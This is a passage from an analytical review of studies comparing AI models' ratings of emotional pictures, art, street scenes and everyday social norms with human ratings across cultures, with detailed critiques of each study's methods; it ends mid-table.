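Psychologists also keep collections of emotional pictures, such as a smiling baby or a car crash, with published ratings of how people respond to them. The ratings usually include *valence*, how good or bad a picture makes people feel, and *arousal*, how stirred up it makes them feel.

*Visual Affect Analysis* (Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models on three such collections. The International Affective Picture System (IAPS) and the Nencki Affective Picture System (NAPS) consist of older photographs. The Library of AI-Generated Affective Images (LAI-GAI) contains synthetic pictures rated by an international sample. Sixteen models named the main emotion each picture would evoke, and seven rated the pictures on every scale. The rating prompt asked about "an average person", so the models were predicting people's responses rather than giving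 their own appraisals. The table gives the correlations between the models' ratings and the average human ratings, averaged over the seven models.

| | Pictures | Human raters per picture | All scales | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAPS | 692 | 60 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| NAPS | 504 | 39–44 | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| LAI-GAI | 480 | 50–70 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.44 |

(LAI-GAI has separate scales for positive and negative feelings, and the correlation was 0.96 for both.)

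The models did nearly as well on disgust, fear and sadness as on valence, but they did worse on surprise, where correlations averaged 0.39 and 0.54 in the two collections that measured it. Nowicki and colleagues suggest that disgust and fear depend on things visible in the picture, while surprise depends on what the viewer expected. Newer models may be getting better at this. Gemini 3 Flash, the best of the seven, reached 0.82 for surprise and 0.74 for arousal on the NAPS.

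People also agree less about arousal, so some of the shortfall is noise in the human ratings. In LAI-GAI, the averages from two random halves of the raters correlated at 0.69 for arousal. Gemini 3 Flash's correlation was 0.39, which Nowicki and colleagues report as 56% of the human ceiling. That figure uses the split-half correlation as the ceiling, which favours the model. The ceiling for a perfect prediction, calculated with the Spearman-Brown formula, is about 0.90, and the model reached about 43% of that. The same correction lowers its arousal result on the IAPS from 68% of the ceiling to about 60%.

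The word "aroused" may be part of the problem. LAI-GAI also collected ratings of how calm each picture would make people feel. On that scale, the two halves of the human sample correlated at 0.96 and the models averaged 0.84. If calm is roughly the opposite of aroused, people and models can both tell exciting pictures from soothing ones, but people seem unsure what "aroused" means. The scale defines it as heightened physical and mental activity, which could describe delight, terror or sexual interest. A comparison between countries would add the problem of translating the word.

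The models also tended to overestimate how strongly people respond. Their mean absolute error was 0.93 on the two seven-point collections and 1.29 on the nine-point IAPS, about 16% of the scale's length in each case. For the NAPS, the errors in valence and arousal are harder to interpret because the prompt defined both on a scale from 1 to 9, while the study reports using a scale from 1 to 7.

An instruction can change the level of the ratings while barely changing their order. Nowicki and colleagues tried 13 prompt variations on two models. When they told Gemma 3 to use the top of the scale sparingly, its error on the IAPS fell from 1.41 to 1.17, but its correlation with the human ratings changed only from 0.71 to 0.70. The same instruction slightly increased the error of a small Qwen model.

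Models can also underestimate human ratings. *Comparing ChatGPT and human ratings of affective images*, which used a collection called MATTER, found that an older model, ChatGPT-4, rated pictures as less positive and less arousing than people did. The direction of the offset evidently depends on the model, the pictures or the prompt, so no single correction will suit every study.

The difference between valence and arousal is more consistent. Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Can ChatGPT rate body-related images like humans?*, gave OpenAI models 80 pictures of male and female bodies, some close to an ideal and some not. The models' ratings were closer to people's for valence than for arousal, whatever the temperature setting. Showing the models a few pictures with their human ratings first improved agreement, especially for GPT-5, although not in every condition. This is a drawback for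 cross-cultural work, because examples rated by one population teach the model how high that population tends to rate, and perhaps its taste, so the model's later ratings are no longer defaults.

Filters stopped Gemini 2.5 Flash from rating 88 pictures across the three collections in Nowicki and colleagues' study, and GPT-4.1 from rating 34, all from the IAPS. GPT-4.1's filter rejected only nudity and sexual scenes, while Gemini's also rejected gore, including predators eating their prey. The newer models blocked no pictures. Comparing all the models on the pictures that the filters let through did not change the main conclusions. But the filters removed some of the pictures on which countries may differ most, such as nudes.

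### Describing the rater to the model

LAI-GAI records who gave each rating, so Nowicki and colleagues could test whether describing the rater improves the predictions of Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One version of the prompt gave the rater's age, gender and country, another gave the emotion the rater reported before seeing the picture, and a third gave all of these. For each human rating, the model predicted the response of an average person with that background.

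The effects, measured with Cohen's *d* (the size of a change in standard deviations), were small and inconsistent. A positive *d* here means a smaller error. With the full description, Gemini's predictions improved slightly for amusement and joy (*d* about 0.10), but not for excitement. For several emotions, the same information improved one model's predictions and worsened the other's. Giving the models age, gender and country without the initial emotion generally made predictions worse, with a *d* for Gemma of −0.21 for disgust and −0.27 for sadness.

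Arousal was the most promising case. The full description improved Gemma's predictions by 0.34 and Gemini's by 0.12, but age, gender and country alone had little effect or made them worse. The benefit therefore probably came from knowing how the rater already felt, since someone who is excited before seeing a picture is likely to report some excitement afterwards, wherever they live.

This is only weak evidence that the models lack knowledge of national differences. The prompts never gave the country by itself, so a bad stereotype about age or gender could have cancelled out a useful effect of country. The test also used single ratings, in which national differences are hard to see. If national differences explain as little of the variance for emotional pictures as for the Accelerator's faces (3.2%), even a model with perfect knowledge of every country could reduce its error by only a few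 per cent. A better test would average the ratings within each country and check whether the model puts the countries in the right order.

The drop in accuracy is more informative, because these two models changed their answers in response to the description, often in the wrong direction. A model that had learned nothing about national differences could have ignored the description.

### Whose taste enters automatic scoring

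All these studies use human ratings to test a model that somebody else trained, whereas automatic scoring systems learn their judgements from human ratings. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, made by the founder of the non-profit organisation LAION, predicts how much people would like a picture on a scale from 1 to 10. Stability AI trained the first versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on pictures selected with the predictor, and researchers use it to judge the output of other generators. The predictor isn't a language model and takes no prompt, so nobody can ask it to answer for a region, and all its scores are defaults.

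Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, used it to score 249,351 pictures from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or more, a common threshold for high quality. The table shows six of the museum's 19 departments.

| Department | Pictures | Median score | Pictures scoring 6.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 35 |
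| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 60 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 1 |
| Arts of Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0 |

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor gives higher scores to Western and Japanese art, which they call an "imperial gaze". The highest scores support the claim about Western and Japanese art, since all 60 Asian works were Japanese woodblock prints. But the median scores track the type of object at least as closely as its origin. European sculpture and decorative art scored almost the same as the art of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania, and Greek and Roman art, usually treated as the foundation of Western art history, scored lowest. As the researchers suggest, the predictor seems to score flat, realistic pictures higher than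 photographs of pots and statues. A fair test of the effect of region would compare works of the same type, such as paintings from different regions.

The second art collection, WikiArt, consists mainly of Western paintings, so it shows which Western taste the predictor reflects. The predictor gave 6.5 or more to 208 of 214 pictures by Edouard Cortès and 168 of 170 by Antoine Blanchard, both French painters of city scenes. Only one of 762 works by Picasso scored that high, and none of 479 by Dalí. Many Western critics and museum curators would not share this taste, so calling it "Western" is too broad.

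The training data offers a more specific one. The predictor learned from about 429,000 rated pictures in three collections:

- Some 60% came from an English-language website for photography contests, where each picture had about 200 votes.
- Another 34% were AI-generated pictures rated by 294 AI enthusiasts. The 50 most active volunteers supplied 87.4% of these ratings, and the collection's own documentation warns that its raters were largely WEIRD.
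- The remaining 6% were pictures rated by 18 volunteers.

The typical picture in the second and third collections had only one rating, so individual tastes could hardly average out, and the predictor could learn the preferences of a few dozen people as if they were general. The predictor's maker also chose its design and the balance of its training data partly by what looked best to him. Photographers in the contests had voted on how well a picture suited a theme, but the training treated their votes as equivalent to the volunteers' ratings of how much they liked a picture.

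Taylor and colleagues' evidence about people in the pictures is also mixed. In LAION's own dataset, pictures whose captions mention women were more likely than chance to score 6.5 or more, and those whose captions mention men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely. Pictures whose captions mention Asian or African people did better than those whose captions mention European or Caucasian people, though perhaps only because caption writers seldom mention that someone is white.

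The audit gives good evidence of which groups' preferences the predictor was trained on. It contains no ratings from people outside those groups, so it does not measure how far the scores are from the preferences of people in, say, Senegal or Indonesia. A low score for a mask does not show that people there would score it higher, especially if they saw the same plain catalogue photograph.

### Agreement with one population

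Most of these studies compare a model with a single set of averages, which measures agreement only with the people who supplied the ratings, but they call the result agreement with humans. Visitors to a website rated the London faces, and their ratings can't show whether another population would have matched the models better or worse.

A high correlation leaves more room for this than it may seem. Suppose that a model's ratings correlate at 0.75 with the averages from population A, as in the study of attractiveness, and that the averages from population B correlate at 0.90 with those from A. The model's correlation with B must then lie within these limits:

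0.75 × 0.90 ± √(1 − 0.75²) × √(1 − 0.90²) = 0.675 ± 0.288

The model's correlation with B could be as low as 0.39 or as high as 0.96. Even though A and B largely agree, the model might predict B's ratings poorly, or it might match them far better than it matches those of A, the population used to test it. The overall level of the ratings is even less certain, because correlations don't measure it.

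Ratings of the same pictures from several populations would narrow this down, and some already exist. *Cross-cultural perception of female facial appearance* used photographs of 180 women taken in China, France, India, Japan and South Africa, and 600 raters from the same five countries, 120 from each ethnic group. A researcher could compare a model's default ratings with the average ratings from each of the five groups, and check whether any match depends on whose faces the model is rating. LAI-GAI also records raters' countries. Nowicki and colleagues put that information into the prompt, but a researcher could also use it to split the human ratings by country and measure which country's averages are closest to the default, wherever a country has enough raters.

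## Street scenes: models prompted with and without a region

The studies of faces and emotional pictures mostly compared a model with a single human population, so they could not show which region its default was closest to. Varying the prompt can show which of the model's own regional answers its default is closest to. The researcher shows the model the same photograph several times, once without naming a region and once for each region named in the prompt, so any change in the answer comes from the prompt or from random variation.

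Zhao and colleagues ran this experiment with 3,000 street photographs, using quotas for country, type of scene and image provider so that no one kind of street dominated. They showed each photograph to GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash under eight prompts. The neutral prompt asked the model to imagine looking at the street and give a brief impression. The other seven asked for the same "as a person with a cultural background from" a region, such as Sub-Saharan Africa. All the prompts were in English and told the model not to identify the location.

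For each prompt, the models wrote a description of 55 to 75 words. In a separate request, they scored the street from 0 to 100 for how safe, lively, wealthy, beautiful, boring and depressing it looked. Each model answered each request once, at temperature 0, which produced 72,000 descriptions and 72,000 sets of scores in total.

### How far the descriptions moved

For each photograph and model, Zhao and colleagues measured the embedding distance (1 minus the cosine) between the default description and each regional one, then averaged over the photographs. The distance from the default was 0.134 for the Europe and Northern America framing and averaged 0.174 for the other six. These distances correspond to angles of about 30° and 34° between embeddings, so the Europe and Northern America framing changed the descriptions only slightly less than the others did on average.

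Europe and Northern America was the closest region in all three models. In an earlier version of the paper, titled *Large language models perceive cities through a culturally uneven baseline*, the furthest was Oceania, at 0.192. Most people in Oceania live in Australia and New Zealand, so it should have been among the closest if the distances measured how Western a region is. Perhaps models associate the word "Oceania" with Pacific islands. In that case, the distance depends on the label's associations as well as on the people it covers.

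The earlier version also reports several checks on a separate set of 100 photographs. (The current version uses between 100 and 400, depending on the check.)

- **Division of the world.** With five large regions instead of seven, Europe and Northern America was still the closest. With 20 small ones, Central America had the best average rank across the three models, followed by Northern America and Western Asia.
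- **Wording.** GPT-5.2 also described how people in each region might perceive the street, without playing a role. The order of the seven regions stayed similar, with a rank correlation of 0.82.
- **Other models.** The order for GPT-5.2 correlated at 0.46 with the order for Gemma 3 27B, at 0.18 with that for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and at only 0.04 with that for Llama 3.2 11B.

Correlations over only seven regions are imprecise, but the last result gives little reason to expect the same order of regions in every model. The finding that Europe and Northern America is closest is well supported for three commercial models and this division of the world.

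### How far the scores moved

Zhao and colleagues measured how far the scores moved with the standardised shift, which is the average change from the default divided by the standard deviation of the default scores. They ignored the sign of each shift and averaged over the six qualities. Scores again moved least for Europe and Northern America, by 0.19 to 0.29 standard deviations depending on the model, and most for Sub-Saharan Africa, by 0.35 to 0.51.

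Ratings of wealth and safety shifted most, while ratings of beauty were relatively stable. The average shifts by quality (0.14 to 0.22 for wealth, for example) are too small to come from the same numbers as the averages by region. If every region moved by at least 0.19 and one by at least 0.35, the overall average would have to be about 0.22 or more, higher than the average for even the quality that shifted most. The two sets must therefore have been calculated differently, and averages can be safely compared only within each set.

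The largest increases, of 0.39 to 0.58 standard deviations, were mainly in wealth and safety ratings when models were prompted to answer as a person from a non-Western region, especially Sub-Saharan Africa. This resembles the reference-group effect. The models may be answering as if someone from a poorer region has lower standards and so sees an ordinary street as prosperous.

Real people might judge this way, but the pairwise choices in Quintana and colleagues' street survey can hardly show it. Testing this would require people in several regions to rate the same streets on an absolute scale, with some check on how they use it.

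### What closeness to a framing means

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the neutral prompt is not culturally neutral. The distances support this only as a comparison among the models' own answers. The default may be close to the answers for Europe and Northern America because it resembles how the models portray that region, or because naming the region changes little. Neither explanation requires the default to match what people there say. For everyday norms, Eriksson and colleagues found that the default matched Americans' ratings less closely than the models' estimates of them.

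A framing may also change a model's description of a street without changing its judgements. A model asked to write as a person from Central Asia may mention bazaars or compare the street with Tashkent. This will change the description's embedding even if the model judges the street just as safe and attractive.

Some features of the experiment reduce this problem. All seven framings add the same phrase about cultural background, so the effect of playing a role cannot by itself explain why one region is closer than another. Zhao and colleagues also calculated distances using what they call stripped text, presumably descriptions without direct mentions of the assigned background, though less obvious regional vocabulary could remain. The scores are the best control because they contain no words, and they too changed least for Europe and Northern America.

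The researcher could also add a placebo phrase with no cultural content, such as "as a person who was born on a Tuesday", and measure how far the description moves. If it moved by 0.12, most of the 0.134 shift for Europe and Northern America would be unrelated to culture.

*Persona Prompting in Multimodal Urban Perception* (da Silva, Ratto and colleagues, 2026) separates description from appraisal. Two small models, Qwen3-VL and Gemma4, responded to 50 street images under 24 personas that combined gender, economic status, politics and personality. For each image, the models wrote a caption, chose tags from a fixed list, rated the scene from negative to positive and justified the rating. Captions written under different personas were only 2.3% to 3.7% less alike than captions written under the same persona, but justifications were 14.9% to 30.0% less alike.

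Personas therefore changed the models' descriptions of a street's qualities much more than their descriptions of what was in it. This fits Zhao and colleagues' result, since their prompt asked for both visible features and the overall character of the place, and a framing has more room to affect the second. But it doesn't settle whether the models' judgements changed, because a model can give different reasons for the same rating when prompted with a rich persona and a poor one. Da Silva and colleagues note that earlier work had found limited differences between personas in the ratings.

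Beneduce, Lepri and Luca (2025), in *Multimodal Large Language Models Predict Urban Safety Perception*, had four models label street photographs from 56 cities as safe or unsafe. The neutral and persona prompts differed only in the opening sentence about the observer's role, and each prompt was run twice, which can show whether a change is larger than random variation. GPT-5.1 labelled 46.5% of the photographs unsafe when it answered as a woman and 24.5% when it answered as a man, while the runs of each prompt differed by only a fraction of a percentage point. The personas described gender, age and race, not region, but the result shows that a single phrase can change judgements, as well as wording, by far more than random variation.

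The personas changed the share of photographs the models judged unsafe more than they changed how cities ranked by that share. For three of the models, the rankings with and without a persona were similar, with average rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.94. The average was 0.74 for the fourth model, LLaVA, which judged so few streets unsafe that many cities were tied.

In all four models, the default labels agreed more often with the male persona's (94% to 97% of photographs) than with the female persona's (74% to 94%). Beneduce and colleagues point out that this is partly because the default labelled few streets unsafe, so any persona that added few unsafe labels had to agree with it on most photographs. The same caution applies to prompts that name a region, because the one closest to the default is by definition the one that changes the answers least.

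### The ingroup preference index

Zhao and colleagues also asked whether a framing makes a model kinder to streets in the region it names. A separate program, a sentiment classifier, estimated the probability that each description was positive and the probability that it was negative. The sentiment score is the first minus the second. The *ingroup preference index* for a region uses only photographs taken there:

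index = (average sentiment under the region's own framing − average sentiment under the other framings) ÷ SD of sentiment for those photographs

A positive index means that the model describes African streets, for example, more favourably when it answers as an African than as someone from elsewhere. The table shows averages over the three models.

| Region | Average index | Models with a positive index |
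|---|---|---|
| Northern Africa and Western Asia | 0.160 | 3 of 3 |
| Eastern and South-eastern Asia | 0.125 | 3 of 3 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.109 | 3 of 3 |
| Central and Southern Asia | 0.107 | 3 of 3 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 0.105 | 3 of 3 |
| Europe and Northern America | 0.053 | 2 of 3 |
| Oceania | −0.019 | 2 of 3 |

The effects are small, and the index can be positive without any preference for the region's own streets. Suppose a model's descriptions average 0.90 for streets everywhere under the framing for region A, but 0.80 under the other framings, with a standard deviation of 0.40. Region A's index is then (0.90 − 0.80) ÷ 0.40, or 0.25, although the framing raises scores for A's streets no more than for other streets. To isolate this preference, a researcher would have to subtract the same gap measured on streets outside the region.

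The index was also much less stable than the distances. When GPT-5.2 answered without playing a role, its index values for the seven regions correlated at only 0.21 with the original ones.

### Comparisons with British and Irish descriptions

To compare the models with people, Zhao and colleagues used 1,000 photographs from Geograph Britain and Ireland, a website where volunteers post pictures of places with written descriptions. They measured the distance between each model's description of a photograph and the volunteer's. Asking the models to answer as a person from the United Kingdom reduced this distance by only 0.005 to 0.016 (1% to 3%), to between 0.518 and 0.525.

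The remaining distance is about four times the 0.134 between the default and the framing for Europe and Northern America, although the two figures come from different photographs. Style probably explains part of it. The models wrote impressions of a fixed length, whereas a volunteer may know the street's name and history, or care mainly about a bridge in the background. But even the models' best imitation of British people could be very different from what British people write.

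The human texts were also more varied. Their average distance from the centre of all the human embeddings was 0.734, compared with 0.391 to 0.418 for the models' default texts. In the human texts, 69% of two-word sequences were distinct, compared with 34% to 39% for the models. Some of this difference was inevitable, because many volunteers wrote the human texts, while each set of model texts came from one model following one instruction.

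The average sentiment score was 0.387 for the volunteers and between 0.823 and 0.975 for the models. These scores measure the classifier's confidence that a text is positive, not how enthusiastic the text is. A plain description of a road junction may score near zero, while mild praise such as "a pleasant, tidy street" may score close to 1. The models' texts may therefore be only slightly warmer than the volunteers', but much more consistently positive.

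This comparison cannot show whether the defaults are closer to British descriptions than to descriptions by people elsewhere. Testing this would require people from several regions to describe the same photographs.

### Comparisons with human votes

Zhao and colleagues compared the default scores with those of an image model trained on Place Pulse 2.0, a large collection of votes in which people chose between two street photographs. Rank correlations were 0.59 to 0.64 for beauty and 0.50 to 0.54 for wealth, but only 0.28 to 0.33 for boredom. These figures measure agreement with predicted human votes, so errors by either model can lower the correlations.

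Beneduce and colleagues compared four models' default answers with the Place Pulse votes. Based on the votes, 51.0% of the photographs were unsafe, but the models rated only 5.5% to 24.9% as unsafe. The researchers call this a bias towards safety. However, Place Pulse voters chose the safer of two streets, which doesn't establish that either is safe, so the 51.0% depends on the cutoff the researchers chose.

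The comparison between cities depends less on that line. Across the 56 cities, the models' shares of unsafe photographs correlated with the human shares at 0.60 to 0.71. The slopes were 0.23 to 0.61, where 1 would mean that the models fully reproduced the differences between cities. Dividing each slope by its correlation gives a rough estimate of how spread out a model's shares were relative to the human ones. This was about 38% for LLaVA and 76% to 86% for the other three models. For those three, the low slopes therefore come more from imperfect ordering of the cities than from a narrow spread.

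Most of the Place Pulse voters came from richer countries in what Beneduce and colleagues call the Global North. Agreement with the votes therefore mostly measures agreement with people from those countries, even about streets in Gaborone and Belo Horizonte. A model could score lower because it matched residents' views of those streets more closely than the voters did.

### Differences between groups of people

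Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the models reproduce differences between men and women, between age groups and between countries. The human scores came from the survey by Quintana and colleagues. Zhao's team made 90 pairwise comparisons for each kind of difference, 15 for each quality. A comparison counts as *flattened* if people in the two groups differ but the model gives the same answer for both. It counts as *aligned* if the model's answers differ in the same direction as people's, and as *reversed* if they differ in the opposite direction.

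The models flattened 81.7% of the differences between groups, aligned with 2.2% and reversed 2.2%. The rest were mixed. When a model clearly separated two groups, it got the direction wrong as often as right.

Ninety comparisons are enough to establish that flattening is by far the most common result, but little else. For one model and one division, 2.2% is two comparisons out of 90, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 8%. Each quality has only 15 comparisons, which makes a figure of 82% uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way, so the test cannot show whether models flatten safety more than beauty. Using three models doesn't triple the evidence, because all three judged the same comparisons.

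Some of the human differences may also be noise. In the survey, each photograph appeared in only about five comparisons per country for each question, so it could get different scores in two countries by chance. A perfect model would give the same score for both and be wrongly counted as flattening a real difference. Coarse scores have a similar effect, because a model that answers only in multiples of five will give two groups the same score unless it estimates a fairly large difference between them.

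The split between flattening and reversal also depends on the scoring rule. The earlier version of the paper recorded only whether a model reproduced or reversed the human order. Under that rule, the models reversed 23% to 40% of the differences between countries, but only 2% to 11% of those by gender or age. They rarely reproduced a difference under either rule. In the earlier version, their success rate was at most 7.4%, and it was close to zero for countries. The failure to reproduce group differences is therefore a firmer result than the split between flattening and reversal.

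### Local raters in Helsinki

*Urban Visual Appeal According to ChatGPT* (Malekzadeh, Willberg and colleagues, 2024) compares GPT-4's ratings of Helsinki streets with people's. Thirteen residents of the city and 11 non-residents, mostly students and university staff, rated the visual appeal of more than 1,800 street panoramas from 1 to 7. GPT-4 rated them once from the perspective of a local resident and once from that of a non-resident. The prompt had three versions, which ranged from a simple request for a rating to a long list of criteria such as greenery, lighting and human scale.

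People's average ratings ranged from 3.12 for the strictest participant to 5.55 for the most generous. Malekzadeh and colleagues therefore subtracted each person's average from that person's ratings, and each GPT-4 prompt's average from the ratings it produced. GPT-4's correlations with residents and non-residents were moderate, at most 0.54. The simplest prompt matched residents best and the longest matched non-residents best, but the correlations differed by less than 0.06 between prompts.

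The study also reports that the distributions of GPT-4's ratings did not differ significantly from people's. This is weak evidence of agreement, because the tests mainly detect differences in level and the researchers had already set every average to zero. They had also refined the prompts in a preliminary analysis to bring GPT-4 closer to human ratings, so the correlations may be higher than unrefined prompts would have given.

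The map of disagreements shows that, relative to its own average, GPT-4 rated suburban and rural areas higher than people did and the dense city centre lower. Malekzadeh and colleagues suggest that the model gave higher ratings for greenery but did not account for the appeal of lively streets and historic buildings. The pattern was stronger with the prompts that listed criteria. Those prompts gave equal weight to every criterion, including tree cover, so the researchers' own formula may explain part of the pattern.

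The study shows that a model asked to answer as a local may not agree closely with local people, though the model it tested is now several generations old. It did not measure a default judgement, because every prompt named a type of person. It also did not compare regions, because a non-resident of Helsinki could live in the next town.

### Local raters in Montreal

*Do Vision-Language Models See Urban Scenes as People Do?* (Mushkani, 2025) compares seven models' default judgements of Montreal street scenes with those of 12 local people recruited through community organisations. The participants filled in 230 forms in French about 100 scenes, half of them photographs and half realistic synthetic images. Each form covered 30 aspects of a scene, from seating and vegetation to the overall impression. The models answered the same questions without a persona.

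For questions with one answer, the score was the share of scenes on which the model matched the majority. For questions that allowed several labels, it was the number of labels that both the model and the participants chose, divided by the number that either chose. Averaged over all 30 aspects, the best model, Claude Sonnet, scored 0.31 out of 1, and the worst, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 0.16.

The human answers were an unreliable standard, which may partly explain why these scores look very low. Each scene had only one to three forms. For questions with several labels, Mushkani kept those chosen by at least half of the scene's participants. With two participants, this includes every label that either chose, so a model could agree perfectly with one person and still lose marks. Models generally scored higher on the aspects where participants agreed more.

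The difference in overall impressions is harder to attribute to noise. Participants most often chose "accessible" and "comfortable", whereas several models often answered "not applicable". This could reflect caution rather than a different taste, since "not applicable" doesn't express a conflicting impression.

With participants from only one city, the benchmark can measure how far the defaults are from these Montrealers, but not whether they are any closer to people in Lagos or Paris. He, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on street images from 11 cities in *UrbanFeel*, a larger benchmark with the same limitation. They report that several models matched or exceeded human consistency in judging beauty and safety. On one of the three appraisal tasks, eight models scored higher than the human participants. But the participants scored only 66.6%, when guessing would have given 51.0%,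 so a model could outscore them without agreeing much with anyone.

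## Everyday behaviour and moral questions: models against surveys of many societies

Most human ratings in the street studies came from a single city or from voters in richer countries. Everyday behaviour has a much better benchmark, because people in 90 societies rated the same 150 scenarios. Researchers can use these ratings to check a model's default judgements, its estimate for each society and the differences between those estimates.

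### The Global Study of Everyday Norms

*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) reports the survey, which 25,422 people answered between July 2023 and May 2024. It paired 15 behaviours, such as kissing, arguing, eating and reading a newspaper, with ten situations, such as a funeral, a job interview, a bus and a party. Participants rated how appropriate each combination was on a six-point scale, coded from −2.5 to 2.5 for analysis. Each person rated only a random selection of the combinations, so the average for one combination in one society typically comes from 54 ratings.

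Local teams recruited convenience samples through email, social media and survey companies, offering money in some places and course credit in others. In the average society, 70% of participants were students and the average age was 28. About 39% of all participants did not pass the attention check, and the pass rate varied widely between societies. This could distort comparisons, because people who answer at random give a funeral and a party similar ratings, which pulls a society's averages towards the middle.

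Some evidence suggests that the samples still capture differences between societies. Participants answered questions about values, and Eriksson and colleagues report that the society averages correlated with those from nationally representative surveys at 0.85 for belief in God, 0.74 for gender equality and 0.73 for acceptance of homosexuality, abortion and divorce. They also found that students' average ratings of everyday behaviour correlated at 0.98 with those of the full sample, though a high correlation is partly to be expected because students make up most of that sample.

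### Four models and 90 societies

Eriksson and colleagues told each model to imagine people from a named society rating a scenario, and to estimate their average rating. Each model answered five times for each scenario and society, in English. The researchers tested GPT-5 first. Before testing the other three models, they registered predictions that the estimates would differ too little between societies and that the models would order societies better for behaviours people consider vulgar. Both predictions held for all three models.

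| Model | Compression | Average cross-regional correlation | Mean absolute error | Level offset | Respondents further from their society's average than the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.87 | −0.32 | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.93 | −0.64 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.68 | −0.19 | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.85 | −0.44 | 58% |

These averages hide a lot of variation. The models made societies too alike for 83% to 93% of scenarios and too different for the rest. The cross-regional correlation was below 0.30 for about half to two-thirds of scenarios, depending on the model. The last column varies even more, with every model doing better than over 90% of respondents in some society and worse than over 80% in another.

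Much of the error has little to do with culture, because the models misjudged many behaviours in most places, as well as how places differ. Their estimates for different societies had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.29 points in the average scenario. This was just under half the survey's own standard deviation, which must therefore have been near 0.6. Someone who gave the worldwide average for each scenario as the answer for every society would have been wrong by about half a point, while even Claude Opus 4.6, the most accurate model, was wrong by 0.68.

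The results remained weak when Eriksson and colleagues changed the form of the question. They asked directly how appropriate a behaviour was in the named society, and also tried a scale from 0 to 100. Compression stayed below 0.6 in every case, and the correlations stayed between 0.2 and 0.35. They then asked GPT-5 about university students instead of people in general, to match the survey's participants more closely. This raised its correlation with the students' ratings only from 0.28 to 0.30.

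The study does not show whether the models lack knowledge about particular societies or have knowledge that these prompts don't elicit. The same models exaggerated the differences between scenarios within a society, so a general tendency to avoid the ends of the scale does not explain the result.

### Kissing, flirting and talking

Accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. GPT-5's average cross-regional correlation was 0.62 for kissing, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for cursing, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The order was much the same for the other models.

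The survey had asked some participants whether someone who disapproved of a behaviour would object mainly because it was vulgar, because it was inconsiderate or because it made no sense. The models ordered the societies more accurately on scenarios where a larger share chose "vulgar". After the researchers controlled for how much societies differed on each scenario, the correlation between vulgarity and accuracy was 0.48 to 0.54. The other two concerns did not predict better accuracy.

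Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences in attitudes to vulgar behaviour than about differences in attitudes to other behaviour. A travel guide may well include a warning about kissing in public, but is unlikely to include one about reading a newspaper in a restaurant.

The survey's results allow another explanation. Societies that put individual freedom and care above loyalty, authority and purity were more permissive overall, especially about vulgar behaviour. But they were stricter about behaviour that causes trouble for others in a particular situation. A model that simply assumed liberal societies permit more would therefore rank societies fairly well for kissing but badly for many other behaviours. With only 15 behaviours, it is hard to tell these explanations apart.

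### Accuracy and development

The models were more accurate for more developed societies. Eriksson and colleagues first removed each society's level offset, then correlated the remaining error with the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. Across 85 societies, the correlation ranged from −0.52 to −0.77, depending on the model.

Most of this may come from differences in how extreme each society's ratings are, although it looks like the result of training on text from rich countries. Suppose a model has no information about individual societies and always rates laughing at a party 2 and laughing at a funeral −2. People in society A rate these scenarios 1.8 and −1.8, and people in society B rate them 1 and −1. The model's error is 0.2 for A and 1.0 for B, so it seems to have learned much more about A.

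All four models spread their ratings too widely in this way, which brings them closer to societies whose own averages are widely spread. Those societies tend to be more developed (the correlation between spread and development is 0.71). The models also made larger errors for societies with unusual norms. When the researchers adjusted for both spread and unusual norms, the standardised effect of development fell to between −0.17 and 0.15, and it remained distinguishable from zero in only two models. The adjustment can't fully separate spread from development because the two are closely related. It is also unclear why the averages are less spread out in poorer societies. Their norms may really differ less from one situation to another, or more of their participants may have answered carelessly.

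The models' overall estimates were closer for Western societies, but the models were no better at capturing what makes those societies distinctive. A different measure shows this by comparing each society with the average of all societies on every scenario and calculating how much of the difference a model reproduces. GPT-5 reproduced 38% of it in Asia and 25% in both the West and Africa. The other models also did best in Asia, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 44% there and 29% in the West.

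### Local languages

Because English prompts might underestimate what the models know about other societies, Eriksson and colleagues repeated part of the test in the survey's own languages, with 30 scenarios in 16 societies. The average cross-regional correlation rose by 0.04 to 0.12, and the mean absolute error fell by 0.02 to 0.11 points. The models' ratings also varied more between societies, restoring 22% to 69% of the missing spread.

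A wider spread of estimates is an improvement only if it reflects the actual differences between societies. Claude Opus 4.6's compression improved from 0.41 to 0.82, which doubled the spread of its estimates, but the share of the surveyed differences that it reproduced rose only from 33% to 45%. The language of a prompt can change how a model uses the rating scale. For example, if Turkish prompts produce higher ratings for every society, Turkey will look more permissive than it is.

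Comparing Algeria with Saudi Arabia is a cleaner test because participants in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the four models reproduced the differences between the two countries, in English or Arabic.

### Is the default American?

Eriksson and colleagues also had the models rate all 150 scenarios with no society named. The table shows how far these default ratings were from the models' own estimates for named societies, in points on the scale from −2.5 to 2.5.

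| Model | Nearest society | Distance from that society | Distance from the United States | Distance from the average of all 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | United States | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4 | United States | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Australia | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
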